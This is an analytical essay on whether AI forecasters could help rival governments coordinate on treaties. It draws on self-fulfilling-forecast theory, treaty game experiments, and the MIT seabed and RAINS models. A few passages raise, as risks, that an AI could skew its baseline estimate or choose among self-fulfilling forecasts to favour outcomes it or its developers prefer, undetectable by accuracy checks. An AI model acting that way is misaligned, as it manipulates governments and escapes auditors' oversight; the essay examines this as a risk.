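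However, the rule depends heavily on the baseline. In the table, a baseline of 65 leads to a treaty of 90 members. If the AI wrongly estimated that baseline at 55, it would answer "20 to 55", the conditional states would all stay out, and the treaty would have 20 members. The mistake would be hard to detect, because once the AI has answered, nobody can observe what would have happened without an answer. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to reports the AI never made as an open question. Until somebody solves it, an AI that favoured one outcome could perhaps still bring that outcome about by adjusting its baseline estimate.

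The least fixed point can also leave out self-fulfilling forecasts, as {20} leaves out 90. Heitzig offers a variant that includes them all, the smallest consistent set that contains the baseline and every single number that would come true if forecast. For the hundred-state treaty, this set must contain 20 and 90. It may also contain other values, depending on what states do when they hear "20 or 90". If 30 of the conditional states joined after hearing that, 50 would belong in the set. If the AI may answer only with ranges, the answer is 20 to 90, since 20 states always join and 10 never do.

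This range doesn't help a state that will join only if it expects at least 60 members. If it guessed the midpoint, 55, it would stay out, and if the others did the same, the treaty would have 20 members. In the restraint game, the even-handed answer is that the chance of restraint lies between 0 and 100 per cent. A government that then assumed equal odds would race. An answer that favours neither equilibrium may therefore lead cautious readers to the risk-dominant one.

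Heitzig's worked example has a similar result. The founder's company has a 40 per cent chance of success with no forecast, and forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each be self-fulfilling. The least fixed point consists mainly of values between 10 and 26 per cent and omits 80 and 90 per cent. The even-handed answer is 10 to 90 per cent, and in his model announcing it gives the company a 41 per cent chance of success, almost the same as with no forecast.

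Heitzig intends the method partly for Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for AI systems that predict without pursuing goals of their own. In Heitzig's account, the design separates a Predictor, which estimates probabilities and learns nothing from the consequences of its answers, from a Scaffold, which determines what to release. If several forecasts would come true, the Scaffold selects one using criteria that people have written down in advance and can audit. The least fixed point could be one such criterion, although Heitzig's rule may produce a set and the Scaffold releases a single output. Bengio and colleagues also suggest preferring the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. This could favour a forecast that a treaty will succeed, but only if someone had decided that the treaty's failure counted as harm.

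### Neutrality and coordination

The table applies each rule to the treaty whose self-fulfilling forecasts are 5 and 80 per cent, with two possible baselines. Repeated updating starts from the baseline. The set-valued answers are ranges. The last row shows what the AI would announce if it were instructed to choose the self-fulfilling forecast that is best for the parties.

| Rule | Forecast if the baseline is 10% | Forecast if the baseline is 35% |
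|---|---|---|
| Best Brier score | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated updating | 5% | 80% |
| Counterfactual forecast | 10% | 35% |
| Least fixed point | 5% to 10% | 35% to 80% |
| Even-handed set | 5% to 80% | 5% to 80% |
| Best for the parties | 80% | 80% |

A neutral rule can help governments that would have been fairly hopeful anyway. For example, repeated updating turns a baseline of 35 per cent into a forecast of 80 per cent. Governments most need a forecaster when they start out pessimistic, but in that case only the last rule produces the forecast that would save the treaty.

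Heitzig thinks the least fixed point rightly excludes equilibria beyond the threshold, because someone who started at the baseline and kept updating would never reach them. That is a good reason if the aim is to stop an AI from imposing its preferences, but a weaker one if the parties consult the AI because they cannot reach the better equilibrium by themselves. Swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would not change which outcome his rule picks, so the rule cannot favour success. In practice, though, it favours the status quo when the baseline is low. The choice of rule also affects the outcome, and Heitzig leaves open whether the least fixed point or the even-handed set is better.

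Aiming for the best equilibrium requires a judgement of what is best, which could come from the AI, its controller or a rule in the treaty. The judgement is easy in the restraint game, since both states prefer mutual restraint. It is harder in Schelling's game of heads or tails, where each player prefers a different match. The parties may also agree on an outcome that hurts outsiders. If oil exporters all believed a forecast that they would cut production, they might gain at the expense of everybody who buys oil.

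An AI allowed to choose the best outcome could also choose one that it or its developers preferred for other reasons. Checking its past accuracy would not expose this, because forecasts chosen for bad reasons would come true just as reliably. An auditor would need to know which other forecasts would also have come true, and why the AI rejected them.

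## Which treaty problems a forecast can solve

A forecast of what other states will do is useful to a state that wants to comply with a treaty but doubts that the others will. It doesn't help with a state that would rather break the treaty whatever the others do. The table sorts treaty problems by the reason a state might not comply.

| Problem | Why a state holds back | What a forecast does alone | What else may be needed |
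|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | It would comply if it were sure that the others would | Can be enough | Verification, if complying alone is very costly |
| Minimum participation | It fears the political cost of ratifying a treaty that never takes effect | Helps a little, since the treaty's own rules remove most of the risk | The consent of any state the treaty cannot do without |
| Rival versions | It wants an agreement, but on other terms | Can settle the terms, and so decides who gains more | Willingness of the losing side to accept them |
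| Free-riding | It gains by staying out while the others comply | Nothing | Penalties for staying out, or benefits from joining |

### Assurance and minimum participation

The restraint game and the hundred-state treaty are both assurance problems, but governments can already reassure each other by talking. Barrett (2011), in *Avoiding disastrous climate change is possible but not inevitable*, discusses an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which six students each received €40 and could contribute up to €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least €120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. The game had an equilibrium in which every student contributed €20 and kept €20, and another in which no one contributed and each student kept €4 on average. The students could not communicate, and only five of the ten groups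 reached the target.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a later, very similar game in Australia in which players could make non-binding pledges. Nine of ten groups reached the target. The two experiments used different people and slightly different rules, but the difference in results suggests that a forecast adds little where people believe each other's promises. It should help more between military rivals, whose promises of restraint are less believable.

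The terms of a treaty can also select the better equilibrium. Barrett (2012), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, calls treaties "exquisitely suited" to this and shows how one could work in Milinski's game, simplified to a single round with contributions of any size. All six countries sign, and each owes €20. If one withdraws, the other five cut their joint contribution to €84. The country that left must then either pay the missing €36, which leaves it with €4, or keep its €40 and accept a 90 per cent chance of losing it, which also leaves it with €4 on average. It would have kept €20 by staying in, so it has no reason to leave. The argument assumes that the remaining members can commit themselves to the lower contribution, which Barrett justifies by the customary rule that treaties bind those who join them.

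Verification helps where a state fears being the only one to comply. In the restraint game, a state that restrains alone gets 0. Suppose inspectors would discover the rival's programme early enough for the restrained state to recover some ground and get 1 instead. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint would then be worth 1 + 3*p* and racing still 2 + *p*, so the probability needed to justify restraint would fall from two-thirds to one-half. Governments that trusted the forecaster only moderately could then act on its forecast.

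Many treaties protect early joiners by taking effect only when enough states have ratified. The Paris Agreement on climate change required at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Suppose a conditional state in the hundred-state treaty gains 1 from joining if the treaty reaches 60 members and loses 2 if it doesn't. The state should join only if it thinks the chance of success is more than two-thirds. If the treaty takes effect only at 60 members, a state that ratifies a failed treaty bears none of its burdens. If ratifying a failed treaty does the state only 0.1 of political harm, a chance of success of just over 9 per cent is enough.

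A forecast of 20 members could come true under this clause only if the conditional states were at least 91 per cent sure of failure. The clause therefore provides much of the coordination that a forecast would otherwise have to provide, and it protects the treaty against a pessimistic forecaster.

An entry-into-force clause can give individual states a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. A forecast that 43 of them will ratify won't bring the treaty into force if the last one would rather keep the option of testing.

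### Rival versions of an agreement

States that all want an agreement may still disagree about who should pay for it. Barrett describes a version of the climate game by Tavoni and colleagues in which players had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything if the group failed. For the first three rounds, the computer took €4 a round from half the players and nothing from the others. This left three "poor" players with €28 each and three "rich" ones with €40 each, and the group still had to raise €84. The table shows what each player would end up with under the divisions Barrett considers and one compromise between them.

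| Further contributions | Each rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes (average result) | €20 | €14 |
| Everyone pays €14 | €26 | €14 |
| Rich pay €21, poor pay €7 | €19 | €21 |
| Rich pay €20, poor pay €8 | €20 | €20 |
| Rich pay €17, poor pay €11 | €23 | €17 |

A forecast that the rich would pay €21 each would fail, because a rich player who cares only about money does better by paying nothing. Equal payments give the poor no reason to take part, and the division that gives everyone €20 leaves the rich indifferent. The compromise in the last row leaves both sides better off than with no agreement, so a forecast of it could come true if the players believed it. So could a forecast that the rich would pay €15 or €19. A forecaster that chose among these amounts would be deciding how to share the gains, even though each forecast would be accurate.

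Two of ten unequal groups avoided disaster without pledges, compared with six when pledges were allowed. According to Barrett, success depended on the rich players being willing to give up their early advantage and the poor players being willing to trust them.

International courts already settle disputes of this kind between governments. Ginsburg and McAdams (2004), in *Adjudicating in Anarchy*, ask why states so often comply with rulings that nobody can enforce. They start with disputes over territory that isn't worth a war. Each government wants the other to give way but would rather give way than fight, as in the crisis where two states can each yield or stand firm. Over time, states develop conventions for avoiding such fights, such as deferring to whichever state possessed the territory first.

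Conventions break down when their meaning or the facts are unclear. If two governments each believe they were the first possessor, both will stand firm and expect the other to yield. Ginsburg and McAdams argue that a third party can then influence them in two ways, even if it has no power to punish and neither side regards it as legitimate. Its ruling can create a focal point, because each government then expects the winner to stand firm and the loser to yield. The ruling can also convey information about the disputed facts, such as who occupied an island first. A forecaster could do the same by announcing which side will give way or by reporting what the archives show.

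Ginsburg and McAdams's first example is the *Alabama*, a ship built in Britain and sold to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. In 1872 a tribunal ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage the ship had caused, and Britain paid although the tribunal could not have forced it to. Almost a century later, the International Court of Justice helped Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands divide the continental shelf, which allowed them to develop its gas and minerals. Ginsburg and McAdams also reviewed all the court's cases and reported strong support for their theory.

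The main objection is that governments choose which disputes go to court. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty*, a 2018 student-journal article, cites a database of judgments by the court and its predecessor that contains only one case of non-compliance. But it also cites critics such as Yuval Shany, who argue that a compliance rate reveals little if states bring only disputes that are easy to resolve. Britain and the United States might have settled the *Alabama* claims without a tribunal. High compliance is therefore consistent with the focal-point theory, but also with courts mostly confirming settlements that both sides were ready to accept.

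Recent cases have included much harder disputes. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, find that compliance with the court's judgments remains strong, but that Myanmar, Russia and Israel have largely ignored its interim orders over the Rohingya, Ukraine and Gaza respectively. The United Nations Security Council can enforce the court's judgments but has never done so. A government that has already chosen to fight does not need help predicting what its opponent will do, so a focal point gives it no reason to stop. Garay and colleagues propose allowing all states to take countermeasures against a government that defies the court, which would add the penalties these cases lack.

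The losing side may also be less willing to accept a forecast than a court ruling. A government that gives up an island after a ruling can tell its public that it is obeying the law. After a forecast, it could say only that an AI expected it to give up the island, so it might prefer to keep the island and prove the forecast wrong.

### When the danger threshold is uncertain

States can face either an assurance problem or a free-riding problem depending on how precisely they know a fact about the world. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played a game in groups of ten. The game represented a climate treaty, though the students did not know that.

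Each student started with €31 and could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive chips at €1 each. The other €20 was there only to ensure that nobody ended up out of pocket. For every chip contributed, each of the ten group members received €0.05. But if the group contributed fewer chips than a danger threshold, every member lost a further sum in a "catastrophe". Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but neither were binding. The groups then played once for real money.

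In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. If all ten students contributed 15 chips, each ended with €32.50. If nobody contributed, each ended with €16. A student who contributed nothing while the other nine gave 15 chips each ended with €22.75, so free-riding left that student worse off. In the other three versions, a computerised spinning wheel set the loss, the threshold or both after the students had contributed. The students knew the range of possible values and that each value was equally likely.

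| Threshold | Loss | Average group proposal | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold was disastrous. In the last two rows, only four of the 20 groups contributed enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss. Their chances ranged from 7 to 20 per cent, and none of them avoided it. Each of the two failures in the first row happened because one student contributed far less than he or she had pledged.

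The incentives explain the difference. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip, and every chip also pays €0.05, so the buyer gets €0.20 for €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so each student wants the others to buy chips but has no reason to buy the expensive ones. Uncertainty about the threshold restores the prisoner's dilemma, and a forecast that everyone will contribute 20 chips would give each student a reason to contribute fewer.

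When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of the students also contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain and the loss was fixed, 82 per cent contributed less. Many of them explained that they had made their proposals to encourage the others. A forecaster that assumed the students would keep their pledges would have been right about the first two rows but badly wrong about the last two.

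Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the level of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. They compared five ranges for the threshold, all centred on 150, with a loss of €15. If the range is *R* chips wide, one more chip within it is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which covers the €1 price only if *R* is at most 15.8.

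| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The figures for 150 and 100–200 match the first experiment's so closely that they probably come from the same groups. That would leave three new versions with ten groups each. Still, the change between the second and third rows is large and occurs where the theory predicted.

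Better forecasts of the threshold would therefore have a very uneven effect. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips wide to 20 made no difference to whether groups avoided catastrophe, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 made avoiding it possible. The required precision also depends on the stakes. With a loss of €30 rather than €15, the formula gives a limit of about 32 chips, so a less precise forecast could be enough if the forecaster also showed governments that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought.

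### Early warnings

Negotiators usually start uncertain and learn more as they go, but the students in Magdeburg faced the same uncertainty throughout. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore tested a warning that arrived halfway through the game. Their 240 participants played in groups of six, and ten groups played each of four versions. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group missed the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

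In one version the threshold was $120. In the other three, the players first learned that it could be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 240. In two of these three, an unexpected warning before the sixth round narrowed the range.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
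| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It may also have raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe, from 42 to 61 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few groups. The wide warning did not significantly change contributions. It also ruled out the lowest thresholds, so the chance of success for a group that still gave $101 would have fallen from 42 to 24 per cent.

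Even after the narrow warning, most groups accepted a risk they could easily have removed. If each player had contributed $22, the group would have reached the $132 that guaranteed safety. Groups instead aimed for about $20 each, which gave them only an even chance, and only two of the ten reached $132.

A warning can also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), 750 people played online in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six versions. Each player had 40 tokens. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned before the sixth round that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. Contributions rose sharply after both warnings, but only 28 per cent of groups given the wider new range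 and 36 per cent of those given the narrower one reached 150 tokens. Of the groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, 28 per cent reached 150.

The timing explains part of this. Five players could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had given 60 before the warning needed 90 of those 100 to reach the threshold of 150. Even when groups knew the threshold from the start, only 64 per cent reached it when it was 150, while all of them reached it when it was 100. A precise forecast therefore works less well when the required action is expensive.

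These experiments are the closest evidence on what a better forecaster could do for a treaty, but they tested only forecasts about the world. No group heard a prediction of how much its members would contribute, so the results do not show whether such a prediction would add anything to pledges. The players also had no reason to doubt the warnings, because the experimenters set the threshold themselves. For a real treaty, the AI would have to be able to estimate the threshold, and governments would have to trust its estimate. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research that places the danger level for the polar ice sheets anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and they consider the uncertainty about such thresholds largely irreducible.

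### Penalties that make a forecast useful

If better knowledge cannot end the free-riding, the treaty has to change what states gain from it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that do not join. If those restrictions cost a country more than it gains by free-riding, it will want to join, provided it expects enough others to join. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships had a similar effect through technical standards for oil tankers, which became more worthwhile for each country as more countries adopted them.

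Rules like these can produce the hundred-state treaty. Suppose that each of the 70 conditional states gains 3 by staying out, but loses 0.05 for every member that restricts trade with it. With 20 members, an outsider loses 1, so it is better off outside. With 90 members, it loses 4.5 and would rather join. The loss equals the gain at 60 members. A forecast of 90 members can therefore come true with the trade restrictions in place, though it would have failed without them.

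Penalties can also make a forecast of restraint work between two rivals. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the restraint game, a player gets 4 from mutual restraint and 5 from cheating, which means racing while the rival is restrained. A penalty of 0.5 for cheating still leaves it better than restraint, so no forecast of restraint can hold. Raising the penalty to 1.5 reduces the payoff from cheating to 3.5, so a trusted forecast of restraint can come true. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the penalty has to be 3 to have the same average effect.

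### Forecasts that cause failure

A trusted forecast that a rival will race, or that talks will fail, can cause that outcome in situations where a hopeful forecast would have worked. In the hundred-state treaty, a forecast of 20 members has this effect. In a free-riding problem without penalties, a pessimistic forecast does no harm because the states would have stayed out anyway.

A forecast of an arms race is more likely to fulfil itself than a forecast of restraint, because one government that believes it is enough to start a race. Suppose that each government has an independent 80 per cent chance of believing the AI's forecast. If the AI forecasts restraint and only believers show restraint, both governments do so 64 per cent of the time. If it forecasts a race and only believers start arming, at least one government does so 96 per cent of the time. If only one does, the other will probably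 arm too once it notices.

A forecast can also change a government's decision when the government only partly believes it. Suppose a government will restrain only if it thinks the chance of restraint by its rival is above two-thirds. Its own analysts put that chance at 80 per cent, so it plans to restrain. The AI then forecasts that the rival will certainly race. If the government gives this forecast a weight of 20 per cent and its analysts' estimate a weight of 80 per cent, its estimate of the chance of restraint falls to 64 per cent, so it races.

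Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes its rival less safe. This dilemma makes mistaken forecasts of hostility hard to correct. A government that arms because of such a forecast sees its rival arm in response and takes this as proof that the rival was hostile all along, while the rival draws the same conclusion about the government.

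As in the bank-run experiments, the damage from a pessimistic forecast depends on how risky cooperation already is. Inspections, entry-into-force clauses and anything else that reduces what a country loses by complying alone would therefore make such a forecast less likely to destroy a treaty.

### An agreement to slow AI development

An agreement between the United States and China to slow development of the most powerful AI systems could belong to any of several of these types. If each government believed that an uncontrolled system would harm its own builder enough, both would hold back without a forecast. If each wanted to hold back only if the other did, they would be in the restraint game, and a trusted forecast of restraint might be enough for both to do so.

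A forecast of mutual restraint would fail if either government thought a lead in AI was worth more than mutual restraint. Suppose China would get 5 from racing against a restrained United States, while the United States would get only 3 in the reverse case. China would race whatever it expected the United States to do, so the United States would race too, even though it wanted the forecast to succeed.

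The two governments might also agree that AI systems become dangerous beyond some level of capability but not know where that level is. Each advance would then certainly benefit the country that made it and only slightly increase the risk to both. The Magdeburg students who knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips were in a similar position. A shared forecaster could help by narrowing the range, but the experiments suggest that narrowing it moderately might change nothing.

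An agreement to slow down would probably need monitoring and penalties, and monitoring may be hard because software is easier to hide than missile silos. Even with both in place, each government would need confidence that the other would comply before it slowed down. A forecast that both governments trusted could give them that confidence, but it could just as easily take it away if it predicted cheating.

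## What makes rival governments trust the same forecaster

No rival governments have yet relied on the same AI forecaster. In at least two treaty negotiations, though, governments with opposed interests relied on a computer model, a different one in each. One model calculated the profits from mining the deep seabed, and the other calculated where acid rain would fall and what it would cost to prevent it. Both worked out the consequences of assumptions that delegates could inspect. Neither predicted whether any government would keep its promises, so these cases show how rivals can come to trust a machine's calculations, but not whether they would trust its forecasts of each other's behavior.

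### The MIT seabed mining model

In the 1970s, several groups of companies hoped to mine the ocean floor for manganese nodules, which also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea had to decide how much these companies should pay a new international authority. If the payments were too high, nobody would mine, but if they were too low, the companies would keep most of the gains from a resource that was supposed to belong to everyone. No one had ever run such a mine, so each side could assume whatever profits suited its case.

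A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, had built a cost model of a mine for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency. *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling, 1978) describes how it worked. If a user entered a new water depth, for example, the model recalculated the pumping power, the best size of pipe and the cost of both. It then turned all the costs and revenues into yearly cash flows, subtracted tax and calculated the rate of return on the investment.

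The standard version assumed a mine that produced three million tons of nodules a year. The company would spend about $560 million before it sold any metal and about $100 million a year after that. It would earn about $258 million a year, two-thirds of it from nickel. The table shows how the rate of return changed when Nyhart's group varied one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Rate of return |
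|---|---|
| Standard version | 18.1% |
| Capital costs 25% higher | 15.0% |
| Two-year delay between investment and production | 13.0% |
| Nickel price 25% lower | 12.8% |
| All revenue 25% lower | About 9% |

Representatives of the mining consortia, banks, other technical schools and two US agencies had reviewed drafts of the study. Nyhart's group developed more than three-quarters of its cost estimates independently of the four main consortia. The model had nearly 200 inputs, and users could change almost all of them, so a delegate who doubted a result could ask what would happen under different assumptions.

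The model also showed how much an authority could charge. If a company was willing to mine for a return of 12 per cent, the standard mine left a surplus worth about $145 million at the start of the project. At 16 per cent, the surplus was $36 million, and at 20 per cent the mine fell short by $24 million before it paid the authority anything. The model did not determine what return a company deserved, but delegations that disagreed about payments could use it to find out whether the source of their disagreement was costs, metal prices or a fair return.

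Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the talks on these payments, reported that the financial experts had needed an agreed set of assumptions from the start and could not have continued without one. The MIT model gave them a common starting point. Under the resulting terms, a company could pay either a royalty alone or a smaller royalty plus a share of its profits. The authority's share rose when the return on investment passed 10 per cent, and again at 20 per cent. Delegates also agreed on how to finance an international mining enterprise.

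*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations that used analytic models. Sebenius argues that a model that appears independent and credible can do some of a human mediator's work. It gives the parties "artificial common ground" on which to test proposals. It also helps them save face, because a delegate can attribute a change of position to the model's results instead of appearing to concede to an opponent.

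Developing countries accepted the model even though an American university had built it for an American agency. Sebenius's *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) suggests that they saw it as independent partly because it was ill suited to their purpose. It had the US tax system built in, and Nyhart's group had said little about the treaty's financial terms, so delegates had less reason to think that anyone had designed it to win the argument. But the model was not as independent as it seemed. In July 1978, Doelling was already recommending it to show negotiators the economic consequences of policy proposals. *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 1984) acknowledges that the US State Department later helped to pay for a follow-up study. Delegates would have had more reason to suspect that version.

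Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, claim that the original model "helped to bring consensus". Nyhart was describing his own work, and nobody can know whether the delegates would have agreed without it. Koh's report is better evidence that shared assumptions mattered, because he did not build the model.

### The treaty's rejection and the mines that never opened

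In 1982 President Reagan declared that the United States would not sign the treaty because of Part XI, the rules for seabed mining, as *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* recounts. According to Calfee, the United States objected to, among other things, compulsory technology transfers to developing countries, central planning and a profit-sharing scheme that Calfee calls "almost communist". The mining industry also strongly opposed many of the draft treaty's mining provisions, according to the U.S. Comptroller General's *Impediments To U.S. Involvement In Deep Ocean Mining Can Be Overcome*. The treaty took twelve years to get the 60 ratifications it needed. By then governments had negotiated a new agreement on seabed mining, which set aside the detailed payment terms that the model had helped them reach.

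Better estimates of mining profits could not have changed the mind of a government that objected to central planning in principle. Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant where the negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

The model also proved far too optimistic about mining. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982) put the total investment for a mine of the same size at almost $1.5 billion, and inflation accounts for only part of the difference from MIT's $560 million. Hillman (1985), in *Mining Deep Ocean Manganese Nodules*, estimated after-tax returns of about 7 per cent. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) observed that, with few exceptions, the consortia were doing little except securing access to promising sites. Forty years later, *Deep Sea Mining Isn't Worth the Risk* (2024), a brief from The Ocean Foundation, which opposes the industry, noted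 that no such mining existed apart from scientific exploration. Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) reported that negotiators were still writing the rules for commercial mining.

The delegates had therefore relied on a model with no record of accuracy, whose main prediction turned out to be wrong. They were able to do so because they could examine its assumptions and because an error would do them little harm. If mining proved unprofitable, the authority would collect nothing, but no country would be less safe.

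Later negotiators did not unite around one model so easily. The International Seabed Authority, which the treaty created, commissioned a new model from a different group at MIT to help it set payments. By 2018 the African Group of states, a Chinese university and the German economics ministry had produced their own. In its comparison of the four models, the International Seabed Authority (2022) listed the African and Chinese ones as unavailable. Without access to the German model, MIT Materials Systems Laboratory (2022) assessed it from a published report and the ministry's answers to questions.

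Nyhart and Samarasan borrow the phrase "the battle of the print-out" for negotiations in which each side uses computers to persuade, confuse or bully the other. They recommend that negotiators build a simple model together, because this exposes unrealistic private assumptions. They present this as an argument rather than a research finding, but the European acid rain talks provide some support for it.

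### RAINS and the acid rain treaties

Wind carries sulphur and other pollutants across borders, so no European country could stop acid rain by itself. In 1985 governments each agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that they did so without an integrated model. For the next round of negotiations, they turned to the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model, or RAINS. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had started building it in 1983. Scientific organisations from both sides of the Iron Curtain funded the institute, and its researchers came from many countries.

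*How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) explains that RAINS linked information on each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them, where the wind carried the pollution, and what damage it did where it landed. Negotiators came to measure the damage against the "critical load", the amount of acid an ecosystem can tolerate each year without long-term harm, which is much higher on limestone soils than on granite ones.

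At first, negotiators wanted every country to cut its sulphur emissions by 60 per cent. A simple example shows why they changed their minds. Suppose Countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes a year, and removing a tonne costs €300 in A and €900 in B. All of A's sulphur falls on a sensitive forest, but only a third of B's does. If both cut their emissions by 60 per cent, they spend €72 million and keep 80,000 tonnes off the forest. Country A could protect the forest equally well by cutting 80,000 tonnes alone, for €24 million. But it would then pay €6 million more than under equal cuts, while B would pay nothing.

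Real negotiators faced this problem with dozens of countries, and they took time to accept that unequal cuts could be fair. In 1992 they asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load would fall from 30 per cent in 1990 to 7 per cent. With minor changes, this scenario became the basis of the Second Sulphur Protocol, which 33 governments agreed in Oslo in 1994. Hordijk and Amann say it saved several billion euros a year compared with uniform cuts.

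The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which 35 countries had signed by the end of that year, covered four pollutants (sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds) that together caused acid rain, over-fertilised soils and ground-level ozone. Nitrogen oxides contribute to all three problems, so a country's best cut in one pollutant depended on what it and its neighbours did about the others. IIASA later extended its RAINS model to greenhouse gases and renamed it GAINS, and by 2007 it was working on a version for Asia with researchers in China and India.

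Governments could check the RAINS model themselves. IIASA's researchers held extensive bilateral sessions to review the input data. A government that thought the data on its power stations were wrong could object before the figures affected its obligations. The researchers also trained people to use RAINS and put information about it online for free. IIASA reported that about 900 copies had gone to governments, companies, universities and environmental groups in more than 50 countries.

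These accounts all come from IIASA or its staff. Hordijk was the institute's director when he and Amann wrote theirs, and Amann had led the work on the model since 1991. Nobody can test IIASA's claim that countries could not have negotiated the multi-pollutant agreement without a model like RAINS. European sulphur emissions fell by more than 60 per cent in twenty years, but Hordijk and Amann attribute part of the reduction to changes in energy use, some of which might have happened without a treaty.

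RAINS also had gaps. The Oslo and Gothenburg protocols did not cover fine airborne particles, which by one estimate shorten the average European's life by more than nine months. When every government uses the same model, none is likely to notice what it leaves out. As RAINS grew, national experts found it harder to understand and check. It could not settle whether protecting forests mattered more than protecting people from ozone, or whether to concentrate on the worst-affected areas. The countries that pushed for sulphur cuts already had the technology and expertise to make them, while latecomers such as Spain were more likely to see the policy as a constraint.

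### From calculating costs to predicting rivals

Accepting a forecast that a rival will show restraint takes much more trust than accepting the results of RAINS or the MIT model. Most of what made those models acceptable would be hard to reproduce in an AI that predicted behaviour.

| What helped governments trust the models | How it would apply to an AI predicting a rival's behaviour |
|---|---|
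| They could see the assumptions and change them | The AI could list its sources, but not reliably show how it had weighed them |
| Experts could recalculate the results | They could run the AI again, but would have no agreed formula to check the answer against |
| Each country could correct data about itself | Each government knows its own plans best, but may want to hide them |
| A mistake would mostly cost money | A mistake could leave a state unarmed against an armed rival |

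The third row may be the most serious difficulty. If a country exaggerates the cost of cleaning up its power stations, other experts can inspect them, but they can't inspect its intentions. Nyhart and Samarasan faced a version of this problem with ONDINE, an experimental program. Two negotiators privately entered the worst terms they would accept, and the program reported whether any deal was possible. Nyhart and Samarasan thought attempts to manipulate the process might be inevitable. A government that confided its military plans to an AI would have an even stronger motive to mislead it.

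Predicting behaviour can also require knowledge of events far outside the negotiation. In 1979, a forecaster asked whether the United States would sign the finished Law of the Sea treaty would have needed to predict the 1980 presidential election, and knowing the price of nickel would have helped little.

### How accurate AI forecasters had become by 2026

If governments cannot check an AI's reasoning, they will have to rely more on its record. AI forecasters have improved quickly since 2023, when GPT-4's forecasts in a live tournament were not significantly better than answering 50 per cent to every question. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that by 2024 the combined forecasts of twelve language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people.

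It also gives older scores from ForecastBench, a test that includes questions about politics and finance. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had a Brier score of 0.096, and the general public had about 0.121. Leading models scored close to the public. A forecaster who was always 31 percentage points away from the result would score 0.096, and one always 35 points away would score about 0.12.

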